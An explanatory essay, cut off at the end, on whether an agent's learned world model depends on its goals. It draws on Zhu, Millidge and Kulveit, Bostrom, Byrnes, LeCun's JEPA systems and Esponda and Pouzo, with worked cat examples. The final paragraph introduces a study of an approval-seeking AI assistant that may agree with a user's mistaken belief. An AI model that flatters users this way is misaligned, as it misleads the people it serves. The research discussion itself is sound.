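# Is a Learned World Model Independent of an Agent's Goals?

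## What does it mean for a world model to be independent of goals?

A world model is a learned representation that predicts how the world will change, including in response to an agent's own actions. Engineers give robots and game-playing programs world models so they can predict what an action would do before taking it, and the theory of predictive processing holds that brains constantly make similar predictions. An agent learns much of its world model from experience, most of which it gets while pursuing a goal. Would it have learned a different model of the same world if it had pursued a different goal?

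The answer matters to anyone who wants to change an agent's goals without changing what it knows. It also matters to the study of human values, because researchers who want to describe people's values separately from their beliefs have to assume that the two can be separated.

The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists several uses of the term, including models of physical dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Any of these can be a good model while leaving out a great deal, just as a model of the atmosphere keeps only what weather forecasting needs.

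### The parts of an agent

A cat looking for food in its first weeks in a new house learns the floor plan without being taught. It expects the hall to lead to the kitchen, finds out whether it does, and adjusts. Predictive learning works the same way. The learner predicts observations and corrects its errors, without labels or reward. The machine learning literature also calls this self-supervised or unsupervised learning. The cat gradually builds a world model of the house, in which the creak of a certain cupboard comes before the sound of a tin and a push on the kitchen door usually opens it.

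The cat's goal is separate from its world model, at least in theory. A goal is whatever ranks outcomes for the agent. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. For example, a full bowl scores high and an empty one scores zero. An instruction in words can also serve as a goal.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, given its observations and goal. Some policies are habits, such as turning left at the foot of the stairs. Others use a planner, a procedure that uses the world model to predict the results of several courses of action, scores those results with the reward function and picks the course with the best score. In model predictive control, a common version that Zhu describes, the agent carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what happened and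 plans again, which limits the harm from a wrong prediction.

Attention, in the psychological sense, is the selection of some available information for further processing. For example, a cat that crosses the living room every morning can see the bookshelves, but it is listening for the cupboard.

In Zhu's notation, h is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, a is its next action, o is the observation that follows, and g is the task, or goal. The policy, π(a | h, g), is a probability distribution over actions, and the reward function also depends on g. The world model, p(o | h, a), is a distribution over the next observation given the history and the action, and does not include g. Training finds the parameters that make the recorded observations most probable by maximising the sum of log p(o | h, a) over every recorded step.

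Zhu leaves the task out of the world model, assuming that the world's response does not directly depend on the task once the action is fixed. For example, the same push moves a door the same way whether the cat pushing it wants food or a place to sleep. The exception is when the task gives information about the surroundings. A household robot told to fetch milk from the fridge can infer that the house has a fridge.

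However, the records come from what Zhu calls behaviour policies, meaning whatever chose the actions during recording, and policies do depend on g. Zhu cautions that an agent that improves its policy inside a learned model relies on that model's accuracy, particularly for sequences of events outside the model's training data. The dependence on g is clearer in models that learn from video with no record of the actions. These models average over what the people or animals on film tended to do, so a model trained on footage of a hungry cat would learn that the kitchen comes after the hall.

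### A disagreement from April 2023

The researchers Beren Millidge and Jan Kulveit argued over this question online in April 2023. Millidge had proposed that the brain's cortex learns a world model by prediction, much as a language model learns from text, while older structures beneath it supply rewards and carry out a basic form of reinforcement learning. On his account, human values are mostly concepts in the world model that people learn largely through language and culture, and that the reward system tags as good or bad. He thought innate drives influence these concepts only loosely.

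Kulveit liked the project but disputed several parts of it, including this one. Kulveit objected that what the world model has learned is "implicitly goal-oriented by being steered by the reward model", the component that scores situations as good or bad. Two of Kulveit's other objections are relevant to how strong that steering would be. The first is that evolution had to instil drives beyond food and shelter, such as the drive for social status, and that these stay active in people who have plenty to eat. The second is that the body keeps supplying reward signals to the later-evolved layers of the brain. If Kulveit is right about both, the steering continues throughout life.

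Millidge answered that the world model is "somewhat orthogonal to the specific goal", because the brain learns it mostly by prediction. In the same reply, Millidge conceded that in an agent that keeps learning, the goal affects what the agent does and pays attention to, and therefore which data reach the predictive learner. Another participant added that evolution may have encoded many of its instructions in attention, as when babies fixate on faces, though Millidge doubted that this affected the argument much.

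Kulveit (2018) takes a more radical position than the 2023 objection. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit argues that motivations connect to the world only through layers of predictive models that are full of beliefs, so that it is "hardly possible to disentangle" motivations from beliefs. In one of the essay's examples, a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering may act to bring them about, because this makes the prediction come true. If minds work like that, the world model and the goal were never separate. The 2023 objection requires only that reward influences what the model learns.

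Millidge and Kulveit may disagree less than they seem to. Kulveit's objection is about what the model has come to contain, while Millidge's defence is about the procedure that fills it, and the same procedure can produce different contents from different inputs. Both could be right, in which case the word "somewhat" obscures the differences between several claims.

### The orthogonality thesis

Both of them borrowed the word "orthogonal" from a well-known thesis about artificial minds, which invites confusion. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that a mind of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A brilliant machine might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island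 of Boracay.

Bostrom places some weak constraints on the thesis. A very simple system might be unable to have very complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine some chosen goal would be easy in practice.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, while the question of whether a world model is independent of goals is about what a learning process produces. Answering one doesn't settle the other. Suppose every agent's knowledge depended on its goal, so that an agent whose goal was to count grains of sand knew a great deal about beaches and almost nothing about opera. The thesis could still be true, since it sets no condition on what an intelligent agent knows about. Now suppose instead that the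 thesis is false because great intelligence always brings benevolence. Less intelligent agents could still differ in their goals, and whether they learned the same things about the world would remain an open question.

The orthogonality thesis is easy to confuse with the claim that knowledge learned for one goal would serve another. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states the thesis as the claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal", and asks the reader to imagine an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. That seems right, partly because people already know about wire and factories, having learned about them for other purposes. But the thesis doesn't depend on this existing knowledge, since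 it would be enough if people could start from nothing and learn whatever making paperclips required. Millidge and Kulveit disagree about a separate question, which is whether the knowledge people already have would serve the new goal.

Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single agent can switch between goals while it operates. Bostrom's thesis is about orthogonality in design. Millidge wondered whether "well factoredness" might be a better name for the runtime property.

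The clearest case of runtime orthogonality is an agent whose world model, planner and reward function are separate, so that an engineer could replace any one without changing the others. The opposite extreme is an agent that has only a policy trained on one reward. If the cat had learned nothing about the house except to turn left at the foot of the stairs to reach food, it would know little that could help it find somewhere warm to sleep. Millidge argues that we shouldn't normally expect full separation because it takes too many resources.

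A world model can be fully separate from an agent's goal and still be shaped by it. Suppose an engineer replaces the food reward in a perfectly modular robot cat with a reward for warmth. The world model would not change, so it would still be a model of the kitchen, where the cat learned to find food. The cat could now plan for warmth, but its plans could only be as good as what the model happened to learn under the old goal.

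### Four claims

"The world model is independent of the goal" can mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule independence | The formula that updates the world model contains no term for the goal | A goal or reward term in the update |
| Data independence | The data the model learns from do not depend on the agent's goal | Agents with different goals visit, notice or read different things |
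| Content independence | Agents with different goals end up with the same world model | Models that give different predictions for the same situation |
| Reusability | A world model learned under one goal serves planning for another goal about as well | Worse plans than a model learned under the new goal would have given |

Rule independence can hold while the other claims fail, as an example shows. Suppose one door in the house leads to the kitchen and another to an upstairs cupboard, the warmest spot in the building. Each door is unlatched on three mornings out of four. A hungry cat tries the kitchen door on 200 mornings and gets through on 150. It tries the upstairs door twice and by chance finds it latched both times. If the cat's world model consists of one probability for each door, the values that maximise Zhu's sum are the observed proportions, which are 0.75 for the kitchen door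 and 0 for the upstairs door.

A second cat moves into an identical house. It has all the food it wants and is always cold. It tries the upstairs door on 200 mornings and gets through on 150, and it tries the kitchen door twice and gets through once. In its model, the chance of getting through is therefore 0.75 for the upstairs door and 0.5 for the kitchen door.

Rule independence holds for both cats, because each divides successes by attempts, and neither hunger nor cold enters the calculation. Data independence fails, because hunger sent one cat to the kitchen door and cold sent the other upstairs. Content independence also fails, because the upstairs door's probability of opening is zero in the hungry cat's model and 0.75 in the cold cat's. Reusability fails too. If the hungry cat is fed until it wants only warmth, its planner will leave it in the kitchen, because in its model the upstairs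 door never opens. With the cold cat's model, the planner would have sent it upstairs.

If each cat had tried its neglected door 100 times instead of twice, its estimate for that door would very probably have been close to 0.75. The two cats would still have collected different data, but their models would nearly agree, so content independence can survive, at least approximately, when data independence fails. If the hungry cat's estimate for the upstairs door had instead been 0.6, the models would differ noticeably, but a cold cat using either one would still go upstairs. To be reusable, a model only has to be accurate enough for the plans that someone will want from it.

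Data independence is harder to secure than it looks, because an agent's goals can also affect what it attends to. If an owner carried both cats around the house on the same route every morning, neither cat would choose where it went, but the hungry one might still watch the bowl while the cold one watched the radiator. Data here means only the information that the learner attends to.

Some of the claims constrain one another. Two learners with the same starting point, the same goal-free rule, the same data and the same random draws must end up with the same model. So if agents that differ only in their goals reliably end up with different models, the goal must have influenced the rule or the data, unless the designer had already built it into the starting point. Content independence also guarantees reusability, because a model that would have been the same under a new goal serves that goal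 as well as one learned for it. But both models may serve the goal badly. Two cats that never left the hall could have identical models of the house, and neither model would help them find the warm cupboard.

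## Does the goal enter the learning rule itself?

The goal does not enter the learning rule in ordinary predictive learning. Zhu describes training that makes the recorded observations as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising an average error. Writing out that average shows the only place where a goal can enter.

### The loss and its gradient

Let θ stand for the world model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's loss on a single step is −log p(o | h, a; θ), where o is what the agent actually observed. The loss is zero if the model gave that observation a probability of one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The aim of training is to find the θ with the smallest expected loss:

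L(θ) = Σ d(h, a | g) Σ P(o | h, a) [−log p(o | h, a; θ)]

The outer sum runs over histories and actions, and the inner sum runs over the observations that could follow. The term d(h, a | g) is how often an agent with goal g has history h and takes action a. The term P(o | h, a) is the true probability of each observation, which Zhu assumes does not depend on the goal once the action is fixed. The goal therefore appears only in d, where it determines how much each history and action counts towards the average.

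A learning program usually reduces the loss by making a small change to θ after each observation or batch of observations:

θ ← θ + η ∇ log p(o | h, a; θ)

η is a small number that sets the size of the change to θ, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in θ that most increases the log probability of what the agent just observed. The formula contains neither g nor any reward.

Suppose the cat at the kitchen door has a model that computes the chance of getting through, q, from a single parameter θ by the standard logistic function. The gradient simplifies to the prediction error, x − q, where x is 1 if the door opened and 0 if it was latched. If q is 0.5 and η is 0.4, the cat's estimate rises to about 0.55 when it gets through and falls to about 0.45 when it finds the door latched. These changes are the same whether the cat is starving or well fed.

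### Why keep wishes out of it?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives an example of why a brain would need such a rule. People don't spend all day opening their wallets, expecting each time to find them overflowing with cash. Byrnes attributes this to their world models learning by prediction. When someone finds their wallet empty, their model changes to fit, however much they wanted the money.

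Byrnes also explains why prediction can't be the only kind of learning. An animal can check a prediction against its next observation, but nothing in its surroundings shows whether it is dividing its time well between looking for food and looking for a mate. That becomes clear only over generations, so evolution had to build in signals that estimate the right balance.

Using such signals to train beliefs would distort them. Suppose the cat's learning rule multiplied each correction by how welcome the outcome was, with a weight of 3 when the door opened and 1 when it was latched. The door still opens on three mornings out of four. The upward and downward corrections balance when 0.75 × 3 × (1 − q) equals 0.25 × 1 × q, which gives q = 0.9. More experience would not bring the estimate down to the true value of 0.75. If the weight on a latched door were zero, q would climb towards 1, and the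 cat would come to expect the door to open every time. Its belief would also depend on its appetite. Once the cat had eaten enough to weight both outcomes equally, its estimate would drift back to 0.75, although nothing about the door had changed.

The bias comes from learning at different rates from welcome and unwelcome outcomes, so a goal can affect the speed of learning without causing it. If the hungry cat learned three times as fast from everything that happened at the kitchen door, good or bad, the corrections would still balance at 0.75, just as if it had practised more.

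Reward does not always corrupt beliefs. The danger is in rewarding them for anything other than accuracy. If an agent's reward were the log of the probability its model assigned to what happened, maximising reward would be the same as minimising the predictive loss. Forecasting tournaments reward people in roughly this way, and Byrnes thinks the desire to do well in them could be one useful motive for an AI.

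Byrnes points out a loophole in the wallet example: people's desires still affect what they look at, read and attend to. This changes d in the loss formula but does not change the update rule.

### Byrnes's account of the brain

Byrnes builds a theory of the whole brain on this separation. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts life with little useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies drives, reflexes and rewards. As in Millidge's proposal, the cortex learns a world model largely by prediction. Byrnes compares this to the philosophical distinction between "is" and "ought". Predictive learning estimates what will happen, and the steering subsystem provides a rough guide to what the animal should do to pass on its genes.

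The two subsystems need a way to communicate. Genes can't specify a circuit that responds to a respected colleague, because people have to learn the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes a set of perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to use the person's current thought to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for salivating or for goosebumps. One predicts valence, the brain's overall estimate of whether a thought is good or bad. The steering subsystem uses these predictions, along with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, to determine the thought's valence. The brain then keeps thoughts with positive valence and discards those with negative valence.

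Byrnes illustrates the process with a first slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before the first bite, the Thought Assessors predicted a mildly pleasant experience. The taste buds then sent signals to both the cortex and innate circuits in the brainstem. The brainstem circuits reacted strongly, and the steering subsystem corrected the Thought Assessors' prediction of how good the cake would be, so the thought of the cake was attractive from then on. The cortex could learn what the cake tasted like from the same mouthful, using its own prediction errors.

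Byrnes's account separates learning signals, but they don't correspond neatly to parts of the brain. In this account, the cortex both stores the world model and generates thoughts and plans. Prediction limits which thoughts are possible, since a person can't sincerely believe they see a cat on an empty desk, and reinforcement learning influences which of the possible thoughts come up. The learning rule is therefore independent of goals for only some of what the cortex learns.

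The evidence so far is indirect. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory, because a general-purpose learner should need less specialised machinery than a large collection of innate drives. The essay also cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and company attractive. But it describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", and neither finding shows whether rewards change the cortex's predictive updates.

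The essay's description of the theory allows for some interference, since the steering subsystem controls what the learning subsystem learns from and when. This is harmless if it only speeds up learning in important situations, as when the hungry cat learns quickly at the kitchen door. But if brains learn faster from good news than from bad, that difference would produce the bias in the 0.9 example.

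### LeCun's modular agent

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an artificial agent with a similar division in a position paper that did not include a working system (LeCun, 2022). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the agent's six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model fills in what the senses miss and predicts what various actions would lead to. A cost module scores the predicted states by how much "discomfort" they would bring, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task.

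In LeCun's design, the goals are in the cost module. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and cannot be changed by training. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as Byrnes's Thought Assessors learn to predict signals from the brainstem. The world model learns mostly from observation. This was inspired by how people and animals seem to learn a great deal of background knowledge "in a task-independent, unsupervised way".

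LeCun's favoured design for the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a predictor estimates the next embedding. The model can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) trains a version that controls a robot, using a loss that adds a penalty to the average squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. The penalty stops the encoder from giving every observation the same embedding, which would make prediction perfect but the embeddings useless. Neither part of the loss contains a reward, so rule independence holds here too, with squared distance in place of −log p.

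LeCun's full design is less strict about the separation than this loss suggests. The configurator may adjust the world model's parameters to suit the task. LeCun also says that the gradient of the cost can flow back through the other modules "for planning, reasoning, or learning". In planning, the agent uses the gradient to improve its proposed actions and leaves the world model unchanged. If the agent also used the gradient to change the world model, the model's predictions would shift towards whatever lowered the predicted cost. The agent could then come to expect less discomfort without doing anything to reduce it.

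It is unclear from the 2022 material how far LeCun meant goals to enter the learning rule. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a neural network that learns by gradient descent, and Meta AI listed how to train the configurator and critic among the open problems.

### What the programme has produced

The systems that LeCun's collaborators have built since then mostly keep the goal out of the world model's training. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included failures, and the team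 used no information about rewards, the task or whether an attempt succeeded.

The goal enters only when the robot has to act. The researchers supply a picture of the result they want, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome has an embedding close to the picture's. The robot plans again after every action, as in model predictive control. In two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, the arm reached its target position in every trial, grasped a cup in 65% of trials, and picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80%. A rival model trained by imitation succeeded in 15% of trials on each of the cup tasks. The new system grasped a box in only 25% of trials. It also needed two extra pictures of intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks, and a camera position that the team found by trial and error.

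Human goals still shaped the data. The people who controlled the arm remotely were trying to accomplish things. Assran and colleagues also filtered a huge collection of YouTube videos, keeping scenes that resembled those in four smaller collections, three of which also supplied tests for the encoder. The filtering raised average test accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Both the operators' goals and the filtering changed d in the formula.

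*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much smaller model, which trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. The model's parameters stay fixed during planning, so changing the goal means changing only the target picture. In a test that involves pushing a block into position, it had an 18% higher success rate than the most similar earlier model, though two other methods beat it at the simpler task of moving between two rooms. The training data can come from expert or exploratory behaviour, provided that the behaviour covers enough of what can happen in the environment, which the loss can't guarantee.

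A newer system, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), partly removes the separation by training a single model both to predict the next embedding and to produce actions like those in its recordings. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA models, and 46.2% on long tasks, compared with 10.9%. The training objective still contains no reward. However, the demonstrators' goals directly affected the recorded actions, so learning to reproduce those actions can let the goals shape the embedding that the model also uses to predict the world. The higher success rates do not necessarily mean that the world model is more accurate, since a planner also does better when it is given sensible actions to consider.

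These are still early results. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that LeCun left Meta in late 2025, that his start-up, AMI Labs, now has $1.03 billion in funding, and that preprints from his circle in May 2026 found current models to be brittle.

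### Learning from reward alone

Rule independence fails completely in an agent that learns everything from reward. A well-known example is the system that DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari games. Networks of this kind estimate Q(h, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a, and a standard way to train them is:

θ ← θ + η [r + γ max Q(h′, a′; θ) − Q(h, a; θ)] ∇Q(h, a; θ)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, h′ is its new history, and the maximum is over the actions a′ it could take next. The number γ, slightly less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Like the cat's rule, the formula multiplies an error by a gradient, but the error is now about reward. Reversing a game's scoring would therefore change the targets throughout training, even though the game itself would work the same way. Training also doesn't directly push the network to represent anything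 that doesn't affect the score.

Many agents combine the two kinds of learning. Maes and colleagues class Dreamer and TD-MPC, two families of agents that use world models, as task-specific because they rely on rewards or on privileged information about the environment's state. They also note that many image-generating world models learn from data that include rewards, so the models can learn what is valuable as well as how the world changes.

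### When feelings are part of the data

Suppose that a model has to predict reward in the same way that it predicts everything else. Each observation then has an external part, e, such as the sight of the kitchen, and a feeling, v, such as the satisfaction of a meal. The loss becomes:

−log p(e | h, a; θ) − log p(v | h, a, e; θ)

The agent's goal affects v. For example, a warm radiator pleases a cold cat but leaves a hungry one indifferent. But the update doesn't favour predictions that feel good. A cat that hates going to the vet reduces its loss by correctly expecting to be miserable there.

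Byrnes thinks the brain works like this. On his account, valence is both a control signal that determines which thoughts survive and one of the dozens of senses whose signals the world model learns to predict. Since people form concepts by grouping things that seem alike, how much they like something affects how they group it. Someone may use the word "cult" for a close-knit ideological group they dislike, but not for a similar one they admire. "Talented" is also partly a term of approval, which makes it hard to judge the skill of a ballet dancer one can't stand. One commenter on Byrnes's argument doubted that the brain needs valence as an input to form such groups.

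Byrnes thinks these concepts are useful as well as flawed. Brains build world models to make decisions, and it helps if the categories already carry information about what is good or bad. Valence can also be weak evidence about facts, because good qualities often go together. For example, a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres.

In a 2000 experiment by Finucane and colleagues, people who rated a technology such as nuclear power or food preservatives as highly beneficial tended to rate its risks as low, especially under time pressure. Reading a short text about the benefits also tended to shift people's opinions of the risks. One possible explanation is that liking a technology directly distorts factual beliefs about it. Byrnes suggests that some participants took a question about benefits to be asking whether the technology was good overall, which would make the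 result partly about how people understand the question. Asking for concrete predictions, such as the number of accidents in the next ten years, would separate the two explanations better.

Predicting feelings formally preserves rule independence, because the update still moves predictions towards what happened, whether or not it was welcome. But it breaks data independence in a way that is hard to repair. If an owner carried the hungry cat and the cold cat along the same route, and both attended to everything, they would still have different feelings to predict. Reward could therefore influence the world model, as Kulveit argued, even in an animal that had no choice about where it went.

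How far the difference spreads depends on whether the model uses the same parameters to predict e and v. If the parameters are separate, errors about feelings can't alter the predictions about doors and radiators, and an engineer could remove the parameters that predict v and keep the rest. If they are shared, learning to predict feelings also changes the concepts the model uses to predict the world, and a model with limited capacity may lose distinctions that don't affect how the agent feels. Concepts shaped by feelings can still produce correct external predictions. For example, two people could agree about every rule of a commune, and about what its members will do tomorrow, and still disagree about whether it is a cult.

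## When does goal-driven data change what is learned?

In ordinary predictive learning, a goal can affect the world model only through d, the share of the training data that comes from each history and action. Whether this changes what the agent learns depends partly on whether its model can represent the truth. It also depends on coverage, which is how fully the data include the situations and actions the model will later have to make predictions about.

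If the model can represent the truth and the data cover everything, goals affect only the speed and precision of learning. A misspecified model cannot match the truth with any parameter values, and its best fit depends on where the agent spends its time. If the agent never visits some part of its world, its data do not determine what it will believe about that part.

### Two cats and two rooms

Suppose there is food in a kitchen 90% of the times a cat looks there, and in the cellar 30% of the times it looks there. A hungry cat looks in the kitchen 90% of the time and in the cellar 10% of the time. In an identical house, a hot cat that wants somewhere cool looks in the cellar 90% of the time. Both cats notice any food that is there, so their data differ only in how often they look in each room.

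Suppose first that each cat's model has a single parameter, the chance of finding food on any look in either room. The value that minimises the predictive loss is the proportion of all looks that found food. For the hungry cat this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and for the hot cat it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Neither value matches the true chance in either room. More experience won't make the two estimates agree, because each is already close to the value it will settle on. After 1,000 looks, each estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is between 0.01 and 0.02.

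If the model has one parameter for each room, both cats learn 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the cellar, but with different precision. The standard error of a proportion p after n looks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the hungry cat, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/900) = 0.010 after 900 looks in the kitchen and √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.046 after 100 looks in the cellar.

A third cat takes all 1,000 looks in the kitchen and learns nothing about the cellar. Since d is zero in the cellar, every estimate of the cellar rate from 0 to 1 gives the same loss, so training never changes the cat's initial guess. In the table, the figures after ± are standard errors.

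| Cat, after 1,000 looks | Model with one shared rate | Model with two rates: kitchen | Model with two rates: cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry cat (90% in the kitchen) | 0.84 | 0.9 ± 0.010 | 0.3 ± 0.046 |
| Hot cat (90% in the cellar) | 0.36 | 0.9 ± 0.030 | 0.3 ± 0.015 |
| Cat that never enters the cellar | 0.90 | 0.9 ± 0.009 | Initial guess |

How much the differences matter depends on the decision. Suppose a cat gets up to look for food only when it expects to find some more than half the time. It would get up if it used the hungry cat's shared rate, but not if it used the hot cat's. Neither shared rate gives it a reason to prefer the kitchen. With separate rates for each room, a hungry cat using either cat's model would go to the kitchen, because the gap between the rooms' rates is more than ten times the largest standard error.

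### Models that can represent the truth

The agreement between the two-rate models follows from a general result. Take any history and action, and compare the expected loss under some parameters θ with the expected loss under the true parameters θ*. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and it is never negative:

Σ P(o | h, a) [log p(o | h, a; θ*) − log p(o | h, a; θ)] ≥ 0

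Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* that because θ* is the best choice for each history and action separately, it is also the best choice for any weighted average over them. Goals change the weights but not the best choice.

In this situation, which statisticians call covariate shift, the inputs become more or less common while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed ordinary maximum likelihood, the training objective Zhu describes, and showed that no method of reweighting the data does better when the model can represent the true relation and the sample is large. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this result to limited samples and to every possible method,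 proving that none beats maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor.

Where the data came from still affects the size of the error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of observations, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information a typical observation gives about the parameters. I_S is for the training data, and I_T is for the situations the model will be used in later.

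In the two-room example, the trace is the sum over both rooms of the share of looks under the new goal divided by the share under the old one. If the hungry cat stays hungry, the trace is 2. If it starts to behave like the hot cat, the trace is 0.1/0.9 + 0.9/0.1, or about 9.1. The hungry cat would therefore need about 4.6 times as many looks as the hot cat to predict food equally well on the hot cat's rounds. This multiple grows without limit as the hungry cat visits the cellar less often, so learning a model for every goal can take a lot of data.

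Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. If so, different goals should matter less as models grow. But their guarantee applies only once the number of observations passes a threshold that grows with the number of parameters, so adding parameters to make a model more flexible also increases the data it needs. They also cite a proof by Ma and colleagues that maximum likelihood is not the best method for one family of models without a fixed number of parameters.

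A model can also go wrong because its inputs leave something out. Suppose the kitchen door is unlatched on three mornings out of four. The cat can hear whether it is latched and pushes only when it isn't. A model trained on the pushes and their results, but not the sounds, will learn that pushing always opens the door. That is true on the mornings when the cat pushes, but a planner that relied on the model and pushed every morning would fail a quarter of the time.

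*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) showed that a world model that predicts only part of each observation can mislead a planner in this way. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, the policy used the missing observations to choose its actions, so the model's predictions may fail when the policy changes. Zhu assumes that the world's response doesn't depend on the task once the action is fixed. That assumption therefore requires a history that includes everything the policy responded to. Rezende and colleagues also designed partial models that avoid the error without having to predict whole observations.

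### Models that are too simple

If an engineer knows that a model is too simple, they can adjust it for a new goal by reweighting the old data. Each observation's weight is how common its kind will be under the new goal divided by how common it was under the old one. The hungry cat's looks in the kitchen get a weight of 0.1/0.9 and its looks in the cellar get 0.9/0.1, which moves the shared rate from 0.84 to 0.36. Ge and colleagues prove that this method is the best available for some misspecified models, as long as the weights have an upper limit.

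Reweighting reduces precision, because a few looks in the cellar count for most of the total. The standard error after 1,000 looks is 0.041, compared with 0.014 for the hot cat's own data. Reweighting also only replaces the best fit for one goal with the best fit for another, since no single rate is right for both rooms.

So far, each cat's goal has fixed how it divides its time. An agent that plans with its model also changes its behaviour as the model changes, and the new behaviour produces new data. The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this process can settle. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's behaviour is the best available given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit to the data that its behaviour produces. If a single agent takes action x with probability σ(x), the best fit is the θ that minimises

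K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) Σ Q(y | x) log [Q(y | x) / Q(y | x; θ)]

where Q(y | x) is the true probability of consequence y, and Q(y | x; θ) is the probability in the agent's model. This is the predictive loss again, with σ in place of d, minus a term that doesn't depend on θ. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if agents keep updating by Bayes' rule and doing what looks best at the time, and their behaviour settles down, it settles into an equilibrium of this kind.

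In one of their examples, a firm charges either 2 or 10 for its product. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price. The firm assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, which is correct if a is 42 and b is 4, but it considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and b from 3 to 3.5. If it always charged one price, its best-fitting model would make the other look more profitable. With no costs, it ends up charging the low price 35 times out of 36 and believing that a is 40 and b is about 3.33.

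Changing the firm's payoffs changes what it believes about its customers. Suppose each unit now costs 1 to make. The two prices then look equally profitable when a is 11 times b, rather than 12 times. In the only equilibrium, the firm charges the low price 37.5% of the time and believes that a is 38.5 and b is 3.5.

The customers have not changed, but the firm now expects to sell 31.5 units at the low price instead of 33.3, and 3.5 at the high price instead of 6.7. Its beliefs have become more accurate about the high price, which it now charges more often, and less accurate about the low price. The low price earns a profit of 34 each time and the high price earns 18, so the firm averages 24 when it could earn 34. If the firm had considered the true values of a and b possible, trying both prices would have led it to the same correct beliefs whatever its costs.

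Esponda and Pouzo also describe an instructor who praises or criticises a student and then watches the student's next performance. The two performances are unrelated, so a bad one tends to be followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one, whatever the instructor says. But the instructor assumes that the next performance will equal the last one plus an effect of the feedback.

An instructor who is never insincere praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one. They conclude that criticism raises performance by 0.8 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by the same amount. An instructor who minds insincerity less also criticises some good performances, believing that this helps. At one intermediate level of concern, the instructor praises only performances at least 0.88 standard deviations above average, and concludes that criticism raises performance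 by 0.33 standard deviations and praise lowers it by 1.43. Both instructors would learn that their feedback has no effect if their models had an extra parameter that let the next performance depend only partly on the last.

A misspecified model can still lead to good decisions. For example, a taxpayer might wrongly assume that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate, when rates actually rise with income. They learn the average rate on extra pounds around their own income, and so work exactly as much as they would if they understood the whole system. Someone who cared more about leisure would earn less and learn a lower rate, which would also be right for them. But either person's model would mislead them at first if their taste for leisure changed to match the other's.

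Two agents with the same goal can also settle on different beliefs. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI assistant that seeks approval and can either agree with a user's mistaken belief or correct it. The assistant expects approval with probability θ if it agrees and 1 − θ if it corrects the user, where θ is the only parameter in its model.

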